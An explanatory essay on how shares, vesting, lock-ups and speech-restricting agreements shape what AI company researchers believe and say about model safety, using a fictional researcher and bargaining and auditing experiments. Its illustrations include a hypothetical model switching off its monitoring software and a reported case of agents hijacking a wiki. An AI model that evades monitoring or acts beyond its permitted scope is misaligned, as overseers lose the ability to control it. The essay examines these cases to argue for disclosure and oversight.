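# Equity stakes and departure agreements: their influence on AI company researchers' judgment and speech

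## Pay, secrecy and credit in AI research

Researchers at companies that build advanced AI systems usually receive part of their pay as company shares, or as rights that pay out like shares. Many have also signed agreements that limit what they may say about their employer, during the job or after it. Both arrangements are common in the technology industry. They matter more in AI because some of these researchers judge how dangerous the systems are, and people outside the companies have few other ways to find out.

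### Where the evidence is

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), companies now produce over 90% of notable AI models and disclose least about the most capable ones. They increasingly withhold the training code, the size of the training data and the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Developers tend to publish the results of their tests for capabilities and risks but much less about how they ran the tests, so readers have little means of checking the results.

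Companies also use powerful models for their own research, out of public view. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what outsiders would need to know about such models, including how long they work without human direction and what share of their changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Regulators are little better informed than the public. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a regulator needs facts about an internal system's capabilities and use to establish that a law covers it, but cannot compel the company to supply those facts until it has established that the law applies.

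There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure can reveal methods to competitors and help attackers get round safeguards, and they suggest giving summaries to the public and details to auditors and regulators. But secrecy means that a published safety assessment may rest on evidence that outsiders cannot examine. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of AI speeding up AI research. The report relied substantially on unpublished material: internal test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey about how Anthropic's models were used within the company. METR had seen some of this material through other work with Anthropic, and it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. It thought the survey in particular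 gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and partly because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

That case is a fairly good one, since the company let a critic in. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, starts its discussion of whistleblowers by noting that most information about developers' practices comes from what the developers choose to disclose, and only in exceptional circumstances from an employee. Independent outsiders sometimes reveal information too. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) hijacked a German wiki site. OpenAI reportedly knew for months but did not disclose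 it until after independent researchers had.

Employees are therefore an unusually important source of information. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, June 2024), an open letter from thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, describes current and former employees as "among the few people who can hold" AI companies "accountable to the public". To do that, an employee must recognise the danger and then be able and willing to speak about it. Shares and agreements affect these two steps in different ways.

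### Shares, vesting and valuation

Suppose Petra is a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities at Halden, a fictional company. When she joined, Halden promised her 40,000 shares on top of her salary. Equity means shares like these, or rights that pay like shares.

She gains ownership of the equity over time, on a vesting schedule. At Halden, 10,000 shares vest at the end of each year for four years. If she leaves after two years, she keeps 20,000 shares and loses the other 20,000.

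The shares' value depends on Halden's valuation, the price investors put on the whole company. A listed company's valuation changes throughout the trading day, while a private company's usually comes from the last time investors bought shares. If Halden has a billion shares and a valuation of $60 billion, each share is worth $60 and Petra's full grant is worth $2.4 million. If investors lose confidence and the valuation halves, she loses $1.2 million on paper, but her salary stays the same.

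### What each agreement forbids

Now give Petra three things that she might want to say in public:

- a secret test result: "In 3 of 40 runs, our new model switched off the software that was monitoring it";
- an opinion of management: "Halden's chief executive is careless about safety";
- a criticism based on public facts: "Halden's published policy promised outside testing before every release, and Halden released its last model without any."

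A confidentiality agreement is a promise not to reveal non-public information. It prevents Petra from disclosing the test result, and would do so even if the model had behaved perfectly in all 40 runs, because the promise covers flattering secrets as well as embarrassing ones. She can still call the chief executive careless and point out that Halden skipped the outside testing. But if her low opinion of the chief executive comes from what she heard in meetings, she can't explain what it is based on. Outsiders then learn that a researcher is worried without learning why, which makes her concern easy to dismiss.

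The promise of confidentiality normally holds even when the listener is sympathetic and discreet. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI-safety organisation. Nolan reports that OpenAI said they had broken its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reports that the three dispute their dismissals and warn of a "chilling" effect on other employees. When Nolan wrote, the public did not know exactly what they had allegedly shared, which makes it hard for an outsider to say who is right.

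A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise the company. It bars Petra from sharing her opinion of the chief executive and from complaining about the missing tests, even though anyone could verify that complaint by reading the policy and checking the release. It also bars her from disclosing the secret test result, but only because the result makes Halden look bad.

Truth is a complete defence to a claim of defamation, as the law firm Mintz (2025) explains, but a true statement can still breach a promise not to disparage. Berger and Sawyer (2026) note in *Defamation vs. Disparagement Explained* that a negative remark that is true, or only an opinion, typically gives nobody grounds to sue unless the parties have agreed by contract not to make it. Without such a promise, Petra would have little to fear from speaking her mind.

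Courts have enforced such promises against accurate statements. In a Georgia case described in the National Law Review's *Negotiating and Enforcing Anti-Disparagement Clauses*, former employees had signed a settlement that ruled out disparaging remarks, then told others, correctly, that their old employer was "being investigated" for insurance fraud and other crimes. The appeal court upheld the judgment against them. Tone can also matter. In an Australian case over an article by Dr van Onselen, the judge considered his choice of words, including whether he had phrased his statements in a slighting way, according to Clayton Utz's *"You can't say that!" Testing the boundaries of non-disparagement clauses*. Petra might therefore avoid liability by stating the dates of the policy and the release in a neutral tone, but under the Georgia court's approach she might not. That uncertainty gives her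 a good reason to say less than her agreement may allow.

A general release is a document in which a departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer. Taken alone, it blocks none of the three statements. Petra gives up the chance to sue, for instance over a bonus that Halden never paid or over discrimination at work. In return, the employer has to offer what the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), in *Q&A-Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements*, calls "consideration", meaning something of value to which the person is not already entitled. Severance pay would count, but payment for holiday she has already earned would not.

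Courts can enforce such releases. The EEOC gives the example of a laid-off car-plant worker who accepted $100,000 in exchange for releasing all claims and then sued over harassment; the court held her to the release. In another EEOC example, an employee argued that she had no real choice because she was her grandchildren's guardian and her family's source of income, but the court did not accept that this was duress. However, a release cannot cover rights that arise in the future, and it cannot stop anyone from filing a discrimination charge with the EEOC or helping in its investigations.

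The release matters to speech for two reasons. First, employers often attach other promises to it, so an employee who wants the money has to accept a non-disparagement clause as well as waive her claims. Refusing can put more than severance at risk. In the 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, Quartz reported that staff who refused to sign stood to lose their equity. Second, a lawsuit can make a company's records public, and an employee who waives her claims gives up one way to make that happen. Bommasani and colleagues recall that litigation eventually exposed what tobacco companies knew about the harm of smoking.

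### Credit

Open science, by contrast, rewards researchers for publishing. A university scientist builds a career on priority credit, the recognition that goes to whoever first makes a finding public. But Petra draws the same salary whether or not she publishes the 3 runs in 40, and her shares may be worth more if she doesn't.

### What she believes and what she says

Whether Petra's stake in Halden changes what she believes about the model is a separate question from whether that stake, or a contract, changes what she says about it. Simply calling her "compromised" doesn't distinguish between the two, and each needs its own answer.

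Suppose Petra has signed no agreements but still holds her shares. In three of 40 runs, the model switched off its monitor, which could reflect a real tendency or a fault in the test. She looks for a fault and, since few tests are perfect, finds one. She would not have looked if the model had passed all 40 runs. She then publishes everything, including the three runs, the fault and her sincere view that the model is safe. Nobody has restrained her, but her judgment has drifted toward the answer that protects $2.4 million. This is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in favour of a conclusion one has an interest in, usually without noticing. Asking Petra whether the money influenced her would not help much, because she would honestly answer no.

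Petra is in the reverse position. She has no shares and never wanted any, but she has signed both a confidentiality agreement and a non-disparagement agreement. She studies the same three runs, finds the same fault in the test, decides the fault does not explain the result, and concludes that the model is dangerous. Her conclusion is as sound as the evidence allows, but she says nothing about it in public.

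Something like this second case has happened across a whole company. ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, according to Bommasani and colleagues, while the company's public statements presented climate projections as uncertain or speculative. The research was good, but the company didn't convey it accurately to the public.

Equity can keep a researcher quiet even when no contract requires silence. Suppose Petra holds shares, has made no promises to anyone, and is convinced that the model is dangerous. She may still withhold a warning that could halve the company's valuation, or soften it until no investor would notice. Her shares then affect what she says but not what she believes. Unlike a researcher who has talked herself into thinking the model is safe, Petra knows what she is doing.

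Equity can affect what researchers believe, what they say, or both, while a speech agreement directly affects only what they say. Testing whether shares bias judgment would mean comparing people with and without a stake who are looking at the same facts, whereas an inquiry into whether a contract restrains speech can begin with its text. The remedies also differ. If Halden cancelled Petra's non-disparagement agreement, she would be free to criticise the company but no less inclined to think well of it. Selling all her shares might help her see the three runs more clearly, but she would still be unable to tell anyone about them.

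## How company shares tie a researcher's wealth to valuation

Petra's grant at Halden was simpler than most. A real grant passes through several stages between the offer letter and the payout, and what a researcher could lose from bad news depends on the stage her grant has reached.

### The life of a grant

A company can award equity as shares, options or restricted stock units (RSUs). An option is the right to buy a share later at an "exercise price", which the company sets on the day of the award. An RSU is a promise of a free share once the employee meets certain conditions, usually still working there on a given date.

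Options are worth most to people who join early. Holders of Anthropic's outstanding options can buy shares at an average of $2.91 each, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), which draws on the company's final prospectus. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83, so the average option was worth about $80. An option with an exercise price of $60 would have been worth only $23. If bad news then cut the share price by 10%, the $60 option would lose 36% of its value, compared with about 10% for the $2.91 option.

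At most start-ups, none of an employee's equity award vests for a year, and then the first 25% vests at once, as Walker (2025) explains in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*. Some AI companies have shortened or dropped this wait. OpenAI cut it from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was ending it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025), which relays a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. Elon Musk's xAI made a similar change in summer 2025. OpenAI said it wanted new employees to be able to take risks without worrying that the company might dismiss them before they owned anything, as Nusca (2025) recounts in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*. Walker attributes the change to competition for engineers.

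Removing the one-year wait reduces how much a researcher can lose by dissenting early. With the wait, Halden could dismiss Petra after eleven months and she would leave with no shares. If her 40,000 shares vested monthly from the start, she would leave with 9,167 of them, worth $550,000 at $60 each, and lose the other 30,833.

Vesting continues for as long as the employee stays, even for some founders. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and president, each draw a salary of $1.4 million. Each also received about 2.9 million RSUs in 2026, worth some $244 million at the offer price. Those RSUs, awarded in February and July, began to pay out only with the listing, in quarterly instalments over several years, and only while the Amodeis remain at the company. Repeated awards like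 these can keep an employee's unvested equity from shrinking over time, so leaving may always mean forfeiting a large amount. Jacob Coxon, for example, forfeited equity when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026.

Staff who own shares in a private company usually have to wait for a tender offer to sell them. This is an organised sale to approved buyers in which the company sets the date, the price and who may take part. OpenAI once threatened to exclude former staff from these sales. Other sales can be risky for the buyer. In May 2026 Anthropic warned that it did not permit special-purpose vehicles, which pool investors' money for a single purchase, to buy its stock. But Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) notes that some of these vehicles sign side agreements with authorised shareholders, which are hard for a company to police. Such an agreement can pass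 the gains and losses to someone else while the employee remains the registered owner, so the size of an employee's recorded stake may overstate how much they stand to gain or lose from the share price.

A stock market listing gives staff a much larger market for their shares, but a lock-up may bar insiders from selling for a period or limit how much they can sell. Under Anthropic's lock-up, non-founder staff could sell about a tenth of their holdings on the first trading day, 19 November 2026. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists the later releases, which cover investors as well as staff: four between 15 December and 2 February, a larger one of 1.7 billion shares after the annual results, and others after each earnings report over the following year. The stock opened at $111.50 and closed at $88.30 the next day, a drop of 21%, while employees were still barred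 from selling most of their shares.

Under the model prospectus wording in Cooley's *Shares eligible for future sale*, sellers must still obey the company's insider-trading policy after the lock-up ends. US law also forbids insiders to trade on important information that the public lacks. Suppose Halden is a listed company and Petra has just watched the model switch off its monitor in three runs. If that result is serious enough to move the share price, she can't lawfully sell until it is public, and by then the price will have moved. The first person to learn of a danger therefore has to hold her shares while it becomes public, which gives her a financial reason to hope that it doesn't.

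Tax also affects the size of an employee's stake. Aspiriant's *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), a wealth manager's guide, warns staff that options, RSUs and purchased shares can each raise different questions about income tax, capital gains and withholding. In the United States, the value of an RSU normally counts as income when the employee receives the share, and employers commonly withhold some of the shares to pay the tax, which reduces her exposure. Any later gain is a capital gain, taxed at a lower rate after a year, which gives her a reason to keep the shares. Exercising some options can trigger the Alternative Minimum Tax, a parallel calculation under which she may owe tax before selling any shares. If the price then falls, she may still owe tax based on the earlier, higher value.

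### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI used to pay its staff in profit participation units (PPUs). A PPU entitled its holder to a share of the future profits of OpenAI's commercial arm, which was controlled by a nonprofit and capped investors' returns. There were no profits to share, so in practice a PPU was worth whatever buyers would pay in a tender offer, and that price followed the company's valuation.

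In October 2025 OpenAI converted its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and staff now hold ordinary stock. This had a limited effect on researchers' incentives, since the value of their earlier profit participation units (PPUs) already rose and fell with the company's fortunes. But ordinary stock has no limit on returns, while the old structure capped what investors could earn.

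It is unclear how much of OpenAI its staff own. Fortune (2025) valued Microsoft's 27% stake at about $135 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) put the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion, or 26% of that total. That leaves 47%, worth about $235 billion at the time, for all other investors and current and former staff.

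Share sales give a better idea of what individuals have received. In August 2026 OpenAI completed a tender offer of about $7 billion for current and former employees, at a valuation of $852 billion. *IPO前再套现*, a report by 李 for a Chinese financial news site, puts the total of this and two earlier tender offers at more than $15 billion. In June, before that sale, *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) had put the amount cashed out by OpenAI and Anthropic staff at $14 billion. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it had delayed the plan. Its staff therefore still depend on the company to arrange their sales.

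Anthropic's staff were in the same position until the company listed in November. The listing gave them a daily market price and a timetable for selling, but little immediate cash. Existing holders sold only 23.6 million of the 980 million shares in the original offering, according to Anthropic's pricing announcement (2026), and the company sold the rest and kept those proceeds. Employees also receive a special class of stock that lets them vote on a few matters. It has no economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so it doesn't add to their financial exposure to the company's valuation.

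Researchers at Google DeepMind receive stock in Google's parent company, Alphabet, which also owns a search engine, an advertising business and YouTube. If investors attribute a tenth of Alphabet's value to the laboratory, a scandal that cuts the laboratory's value by a fifth would lower Alphabet's share price by 2%. The same scandal at a company that does only AI would lower its share price by 20%. A DeepMind researcher with $2 million in stock would therefore lose $40,000, while an OpenAI researcher with the same amount would lose $400,000. The tenth is only an assumption, and a larger share would bring the DeepMind researcher's loss closer to the OpenAI researcher's. Google also funds Anthropic, and can tie $30 billion of that funding to Anthropic's revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Google's shareholders,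 including its researchers, thus have a modest financial interest in a rival's success.

### How much Anthropic's staff hold

NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that Anthropic's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion in combined equity, and that each of the seven founders had a stake worth more than $20 billion. The other employees' stakes average about $44 million if the $232 billion excludes the founders, but at most about $17 million if it includes them, since the founders would then hold at least $140 billion of the total.

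The $44 million average is roughly right for everyone except the founders, because the prospectus figures show that the total behind it leaves out almost all of the founders' wealth. As EconoTimes explains, that total is the $83 offer price multiplied by the 1.774 billion shares that option holders could buy plus the 1.027 billion shares due under RSUs. It includes no shares that anybody already owned. According to Gerut, each founder holds between 231 million and 244 million shares, but only about 2.8 million of those come from options and RSUs that are available now or will be soon. For all seven founders, that is about 20 million shares, less than 1% of the shares in the total. Adding RSUs that vest later would bring the figure to little more than 1%.

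The lock-up terms offer a rough check on the $232 billion figure. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), they capped first-day sales at 10% of the combined holdings of non-founder directors, officers, consultants, and current and former employees. The final prospectus put that first release at up to 315 million shares, so the whole group would hold about 3.15 billion shares or rights to shares, worth $261 billion. This is somewhat more than $232 billion, presumably because it includes shares that people already owned outright.

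An average of $44 million is still a poor guide to any particular researcher's holdings, because the prospectus gives totals and does not show how the awards are distributed. Early employees joined when the company was worth very little and probably received far more shares than recent hires. If 300 of them held $500 million each, or $150 billion in total, an overall average of $44 million would leave the remaining 5,000 employees with an average of $16.5 million.

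The sum that Compton (2026) described as a windfall in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* included $85 billion in RSUs that had not vested when trading began. Option holders would also have to pay about $5 billion to exercise their options, and tax would reduce the gains further. But unvested equity may influence researchers more than money in the bank, since the company can still take it away.

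### What a disclosure costs

A short formula shows how closely a researcher's wealth follows the company's:

**change in wealth = (vested equity + chance of staying × unvested equity) × proportional change in valuation**

The chance of staying is the probability that she will still be employed when the shares vest.

"Valuation" here must mean the value of the existing shares. A company's total valuation also rises when investors put in new money, which doesn't make existing shareholders richer. OpenAI's total valuation rose 70%, from about $500 billion in October 2025 to $852 billion in 2026, but investors put in $122 billion in March 2026. If the later valuation includes that money, as such figures usually do, the older shares gained at most about 46%.

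A researcher with 100,000 Anthropic shares would have $8.3 million in stock at the offer price of $83. If 60,000 shares have vested and she has a 75% chance of staying until the other 40,000 do, her exposure is $4.98 million plus three quarters of $3.32 million, or $7.47 million.

On the first day of trading, the share price rose by 17%, to about $97. Suppose a researcher then publishes a safety finding that cuts the price by 2%, and Anthropic dismisses her for it.

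| Event | Calculation | Change in her wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Price rises 17% on the first day | $7.47 million × 0.17 | +$1.27 million |
| Disclosure cuts the price by 2% | $8.74 million × 0.02 | −$0.17 million |
| Dismissal costs her the unvested shares | 0.75 × 40,000 × $95.17 | −$2.86 million |

The 2% fall in the share price costs her about $175,000, and dismissal costs her sixteen times as much, so a 6% risk of dismissal should worry her as much as a certain 2% fall. She therefore has more reason to fear how her employer will react than how the share price will move.

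By contrast, a founder with 240 million shares, nearly all of which are already his, would lose a small part of his fortune if he were dismissed, but the same 2% fall in the share price would cost him $466 million. The people who decide whether to release a model therefore have the most to lose from a fall in the share price, while those who test it may worry more about keeping their jobs.

Her colleagues would lose money too. A 2% fall from the first-day closing price would take about $5.4 billion off the value of the staff's options and RSUs, or roughly $1 million per employee on average. The formula doesn't include their losses, but a researcher who works with them would probably take those losses into account.

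The 2% is an assumption, and many safety findings would not move the share price at all. At a private company, even a serious finding does not change the paper value of the shares until the next funding round or tender offer, and investors may have forgotten about it by then.

### What weakens or alters the tie

The simplest way for a researcher to weaken the tie is to sell shares. If she sold half of her vested OpenAI equity in a tender offer and put the proceeds into a broad index fund, she would halve the vested part of her exposure. The fund would still contain some AI companies, but bad news about one of them would hardly affect it. She can't sell unvested equity, however, and if her grant is large, that equity may still be most of her wealth even after she sells everything she can.

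Pledging stock to charity splits the effect of a change in valuation between the founder and the causes the founder supports. Each of Anthropic's founders has promised 80% of their stock to philanthropy, though Gerut notes that the pledges are not legally binding. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, puts each founder's holding at about 240 million shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price. A founder who honours the pledge keeps about $4 billion, so a 2% fall in the share price costs the founder $80 million and the causes $320 million.

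Whether this makes him more impartial depends on why he wants the money. If he wants it for himself, his personal stake is now a fifth of what it was. If he thinks his donations will save lives, the whole $400 million still matters to him, and he may find it easier to justify protecting the valuation because the money is for other people. A donor can also keep influence over the company after giving shares away. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

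Some researchers hold equity in a former employer that now competes with their current one. AI researchers often move between companies; Nolan (2026) notes in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI. Suppose an Anthropic researcher has $3 million in Anthropic shares and still holds $3 million in OpenAI shares. If OpenAI releases a better model and its shares rise by 5% while Anthropic's fall by 5%, the total value of her shares doesn't change. She has less of a stake in which company wins, and can perhaps compare their models more fairly. But if a new law or a frightening accident takes 10% off both, she loses $600,000, twice what she would have lost on her Anthropic shares alone, so the second holding makes her less neutral about whether the companies should be racing at all.

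Anthropic's leaders have argued that the listing will strengthen the company's caution. NPR quotes Dario Amodei as saying that the company would take as long as necessary over safety and that the new money "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". A company with plenty of cash can afford to delay a product, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $131 billion on hand even before the listing. But that cash does not keep an employee's shares from falling if the delay disappoints investors. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that when safety decisions hurt profits, the stock price will react.

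### Overstating capability

Equity can give a researcher a reason to exaggerate what a model can do, as well as a reason to play down its dangers. Investors in AI companies are paying largely for abilities that they expect future models to have. In February 2023, an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard contained a factual error about a telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. The error suggested that Google was behind its competitors, rather than that Bard was dangerous.

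The same finding is often evidence of both capability and danger. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan built on AI that improves AI, which the company says it needs to keep up with its rivals. He also thinks the filing considerably understates the danger. A researcher with shares might have to estimate how much the company's models are speeding up its own research. A high estimate would support the business plan, but it would also support the case for stricter safeguards or a pause, so her financial interest doesn't clearly favour a high or a low number. She would benefit most from concluding that the models are speeding up research a great deal and that the company has the risks under control.

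An AI model's high score on a hacking test can attract security customers. Evidence that the model used those skills against its own developer would be much less welcome. A researcher who owns shares in the company might therefore be quite reliable about the score but less reliable about whether the model can be trusted.

This is also why warnings about AI in general are weak evidence of whether equity has influenced the person giving them. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society", and people still bought the shares. Such a warning applies to every company in the industry, and it implies that the technology is powerful. A researcher with Anthropic shares would stand to lose more money by saying that the company's latest model had failed a particular test, because that statement would apply to Anthropic alone.

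Shareholders have some reason to want real safety, because a disaster that ruined the company would make their shares worthless. Long vesting schedules and lock-ups also make it hard for employees to sell beforehand. Equity may well make a researcher more careful about risks that would mainly hurt the company. But she can lose no more than her stake, however many people a disaster harms, and her shares give her no financial reason to prevent harm that doesn't lower their price.

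## Evidence that a financial stake distorts judgment

A researcher who owns shares has reason to hope that her company's models are safe, but she may still judge them accurately. The best evidence on whether such hopes affect judgment comes from outside AI, mainly from studies of law students, auditors, bankers and medical researchers. Some of these studies examine what people believe, while others examine only what they publish.

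### Four ways to reach a favourable answer

A company full of shareholders could produce assessments that are too favourable even if nobody there reasons badly. Another possible cause is motivated reasoning, a form of bad reasoning, as when Petra looks for a fault in the test because Halden's model failed it. If this is common, two equally able people who see the same 40 runs will tend to disagree when only one of them owns shares. An experimenter could check this by assigning stakes at random, showing everyone the same evidence and paying for accurate answers, so that nobody gains by misstating her view.

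A stake can also affect which questions people study. Halden's staff might run twenty careful studies of how well the model defends customers against hackers but never study whether it would deceive its own developers. Every result could be correct, and outsiders who repeated the studies would get the same answers. Detecting this distortion would require comparing the topics Halden studies with those chosen by researchers without a stake.

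The overall level of concern among Halden's researchers also depends on who works there. Suppose 20 of its 100 safety researchers think the model is dangerous, and 10 of those 20 resign. The proportion of worried researchers falls from 20% to 11%, although nobody has changed their mind. If this selection explains why a company's staff are optimistic, new recruits should already be optimistic when they join, and their views should change little as their equity grows. Unvested equity may partly counteract selection by giving worried researchers a reason to stay.

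Petra may also pick up her opinions from colleagues who have the same stake. If she is conforming, her view will depend more on what her team owns than on what she owns. A contractor with no shares who works every day with shareholders should become about as optimistic as they are, and a shareholder who works mostly with outsiders should be less optimistic. Some people conform only in meetings, so anyone testing this would have to ask for their opinions in private.

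Experiments can separate these explanations better than surveys can, because random assignment rules out selection and giving everyone the same material rules out differences in the questions people choose.

### Learning one's side

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues used both methods in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of people the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. One person played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement. If they failed, the payment would be the amount a real judge had awarded after reading the same material.

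The stakes were small. According to *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), the driver started with $10, and each dollar stood for $10,000 of damages. Every five minutes of delay cost both sides money. Before negotiating, each participant guessed what the judge had awarded and earned an extra dollar if the guess was within $5,000 of the actual award.

The experimenters told some participants which side they were on before they read the testimony. Others read it and made their guesses first, and learned their side just before the negotiation. Pairs who knew their sides while reading were more likely to fail to reach a settlement. Everyone knew their side by the time they began to bargain, so a simple wish for more money can't explain the difference. Knowing their sides seems to have changed how people read the testimony.

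In this series of experiments, motorcyclists' guesses about the award were on average almost twice as high as drivers' guesses. This is evidence that their beliefs had changed, because a slanted guess made it harder to earn the bonus. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information. Autor's notes include the hypothesis that it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate already made. If so, Petra's judgment is more at risk of bias because she received her shares before she saw the 40 runs.

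In a follow-up experiment, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (*Creating Convergence*, 1997) gave the same lawsuit to 98 business students, whose results counted towards their grades. To test a remedy, they had both students in 23 of the 49 pairs first list the weaknesses of their own case.

| | No list (26 pairs) | List of own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two sides' predictions of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
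| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |

In the group's earlier research, telling people about the bias did not correct it. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Knowing, or even declaring, that she has a financial interest may therefore do little to make Petra's judgment more accurate.

Later attempts to repeat this kind of research have had mixed results. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. People who knew their side before reading were again less likely to settle, and the way they weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole difference. But the effect was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner attribute that result to the small effect size and call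 their replication successful. A cautious reader might accept the direction of the original finding but expect a considerably smaller effect.

Verrina (2023), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, tried to replicate another finding, that people convince themselves others are selfish when this excuses their own selfishness. With a larger sample than the original study, Verrina did not find the effect, and if anything beliefs leaned the other way. Judging other people's motives differs from interpreting a test result, but the failed replication does show that giving people a reason to hold a self-serving belief does not reliably produce one.

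### Money or loyalty?

In the lawsuit experiments, people who took a side also stood to gain from it. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) studied people who had a side but no money at stake. Spamann randomly assigned 391 law students to argue for the government, argue for the defendant or act as judge in a mock appeal about insider trading. Afterwards, they predicted in an anonymous survey who would win in the Supreme Court. Half of the government's advocates predicted a win for the government, compared with 40% of the students acting as judges and a fifth of the defendant's advocates.

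Most of these students had learned their side no more than 40 minutes earlier. One class had known its side for five days, and its members were about equally biased. Spamann also reminded some students that they were now giving a neutral opinion. The gap between the two sides was 26 percentage points among students who saw the reminder and 31 points among those in comparable classes who did not. That difference could easily be due to chance, although the study was too small to rule out a real benefit. The overall gap is an average, and Spamann points out that it is consistent with 70% of the students having no bias.

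He avoids the term "motivated reasoning" for this effect. Earlier research had found that the bias continues after people give up the role and no longer have a motive to favour their side. An alternative explanation is that people build a coherent story while arguing and go on believing it afterwards. If the same is true of equity, a researcher who sells all her shares may continue to judge her old company's models favourably for some time.

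Auditors have a conflict of interest similar to Petra's, because the company whose accounts they judge is also their client. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) offers a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't notice how far such conflicts have compromised them. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) describes a test for such bias in 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half read that an outside investor had.

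Auditors working for the company approved its accounting in 29% of cases, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. When asked for the right figures, the company's auditors again gave more favourable answers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect was modest, but it appeared even though the employers were imaginary and the auditors had nothing to gain by pleasing them. The experiment probably shows a change in judgment rather than in reporting, but it offered no reward for accuracy, so it can't settle the matter.

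The next experiment did reward accuracy. Moore and colleagues put 112 members of the public into groups of four: the buyer and seller of a company, and an adviser to each. After advising their clients, the advisers gave the experimenter a confidential valuation. They earned $3 if it came within $3 million of the $14 million valuation given by a panel of accounting and finance professors. Sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. When asked how much their role had affected their valuations, sellers' advisers guessed $0.9 million upward and buyers' advisers $0.1 million downward. Together, those effects would explain only about $1 million of the almost $8 million gap. The advisers could only lose money by slanting their confidential valuations, so this is good evidence that their beliefs had changed.

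How advisers were paid made no significant difference to their confidential valuations. Some received a fixed $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some could hope for up to $10 in future business if the client was pleased. Those with a fixed fee were biased too. In an experiment with another 112 people, every adviser received a fixed fee, and the two groups again disagreed in their clients' favour, by about $5 million. Getting to know the client for a few minutes made no significant difference. Of these advisers, 57% bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were right.

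These experiments don't show that equity is harmless. The payment experiment had only 56 advisers, divided among six combinations of side and payment, so each average came from about nine people. The payments were only a few dollars, and a $2.4 million stake may well have an effect that such small sums don't. But taking a side was enough to bias people who stood to gain nothing from it. If Petra sold her shares, she would still be a Halden employee judging a Halden model, and the experiments suggest that a good part of any bias would remain.

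### What bankers did with their own money

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks turned vast numbers of mortgages into securities, and house prices then collapsed. Investigators faced a question much like the one about AI companies: did the people who did this work know that a crash was coming and keep quiet, or was their judgment at fault?

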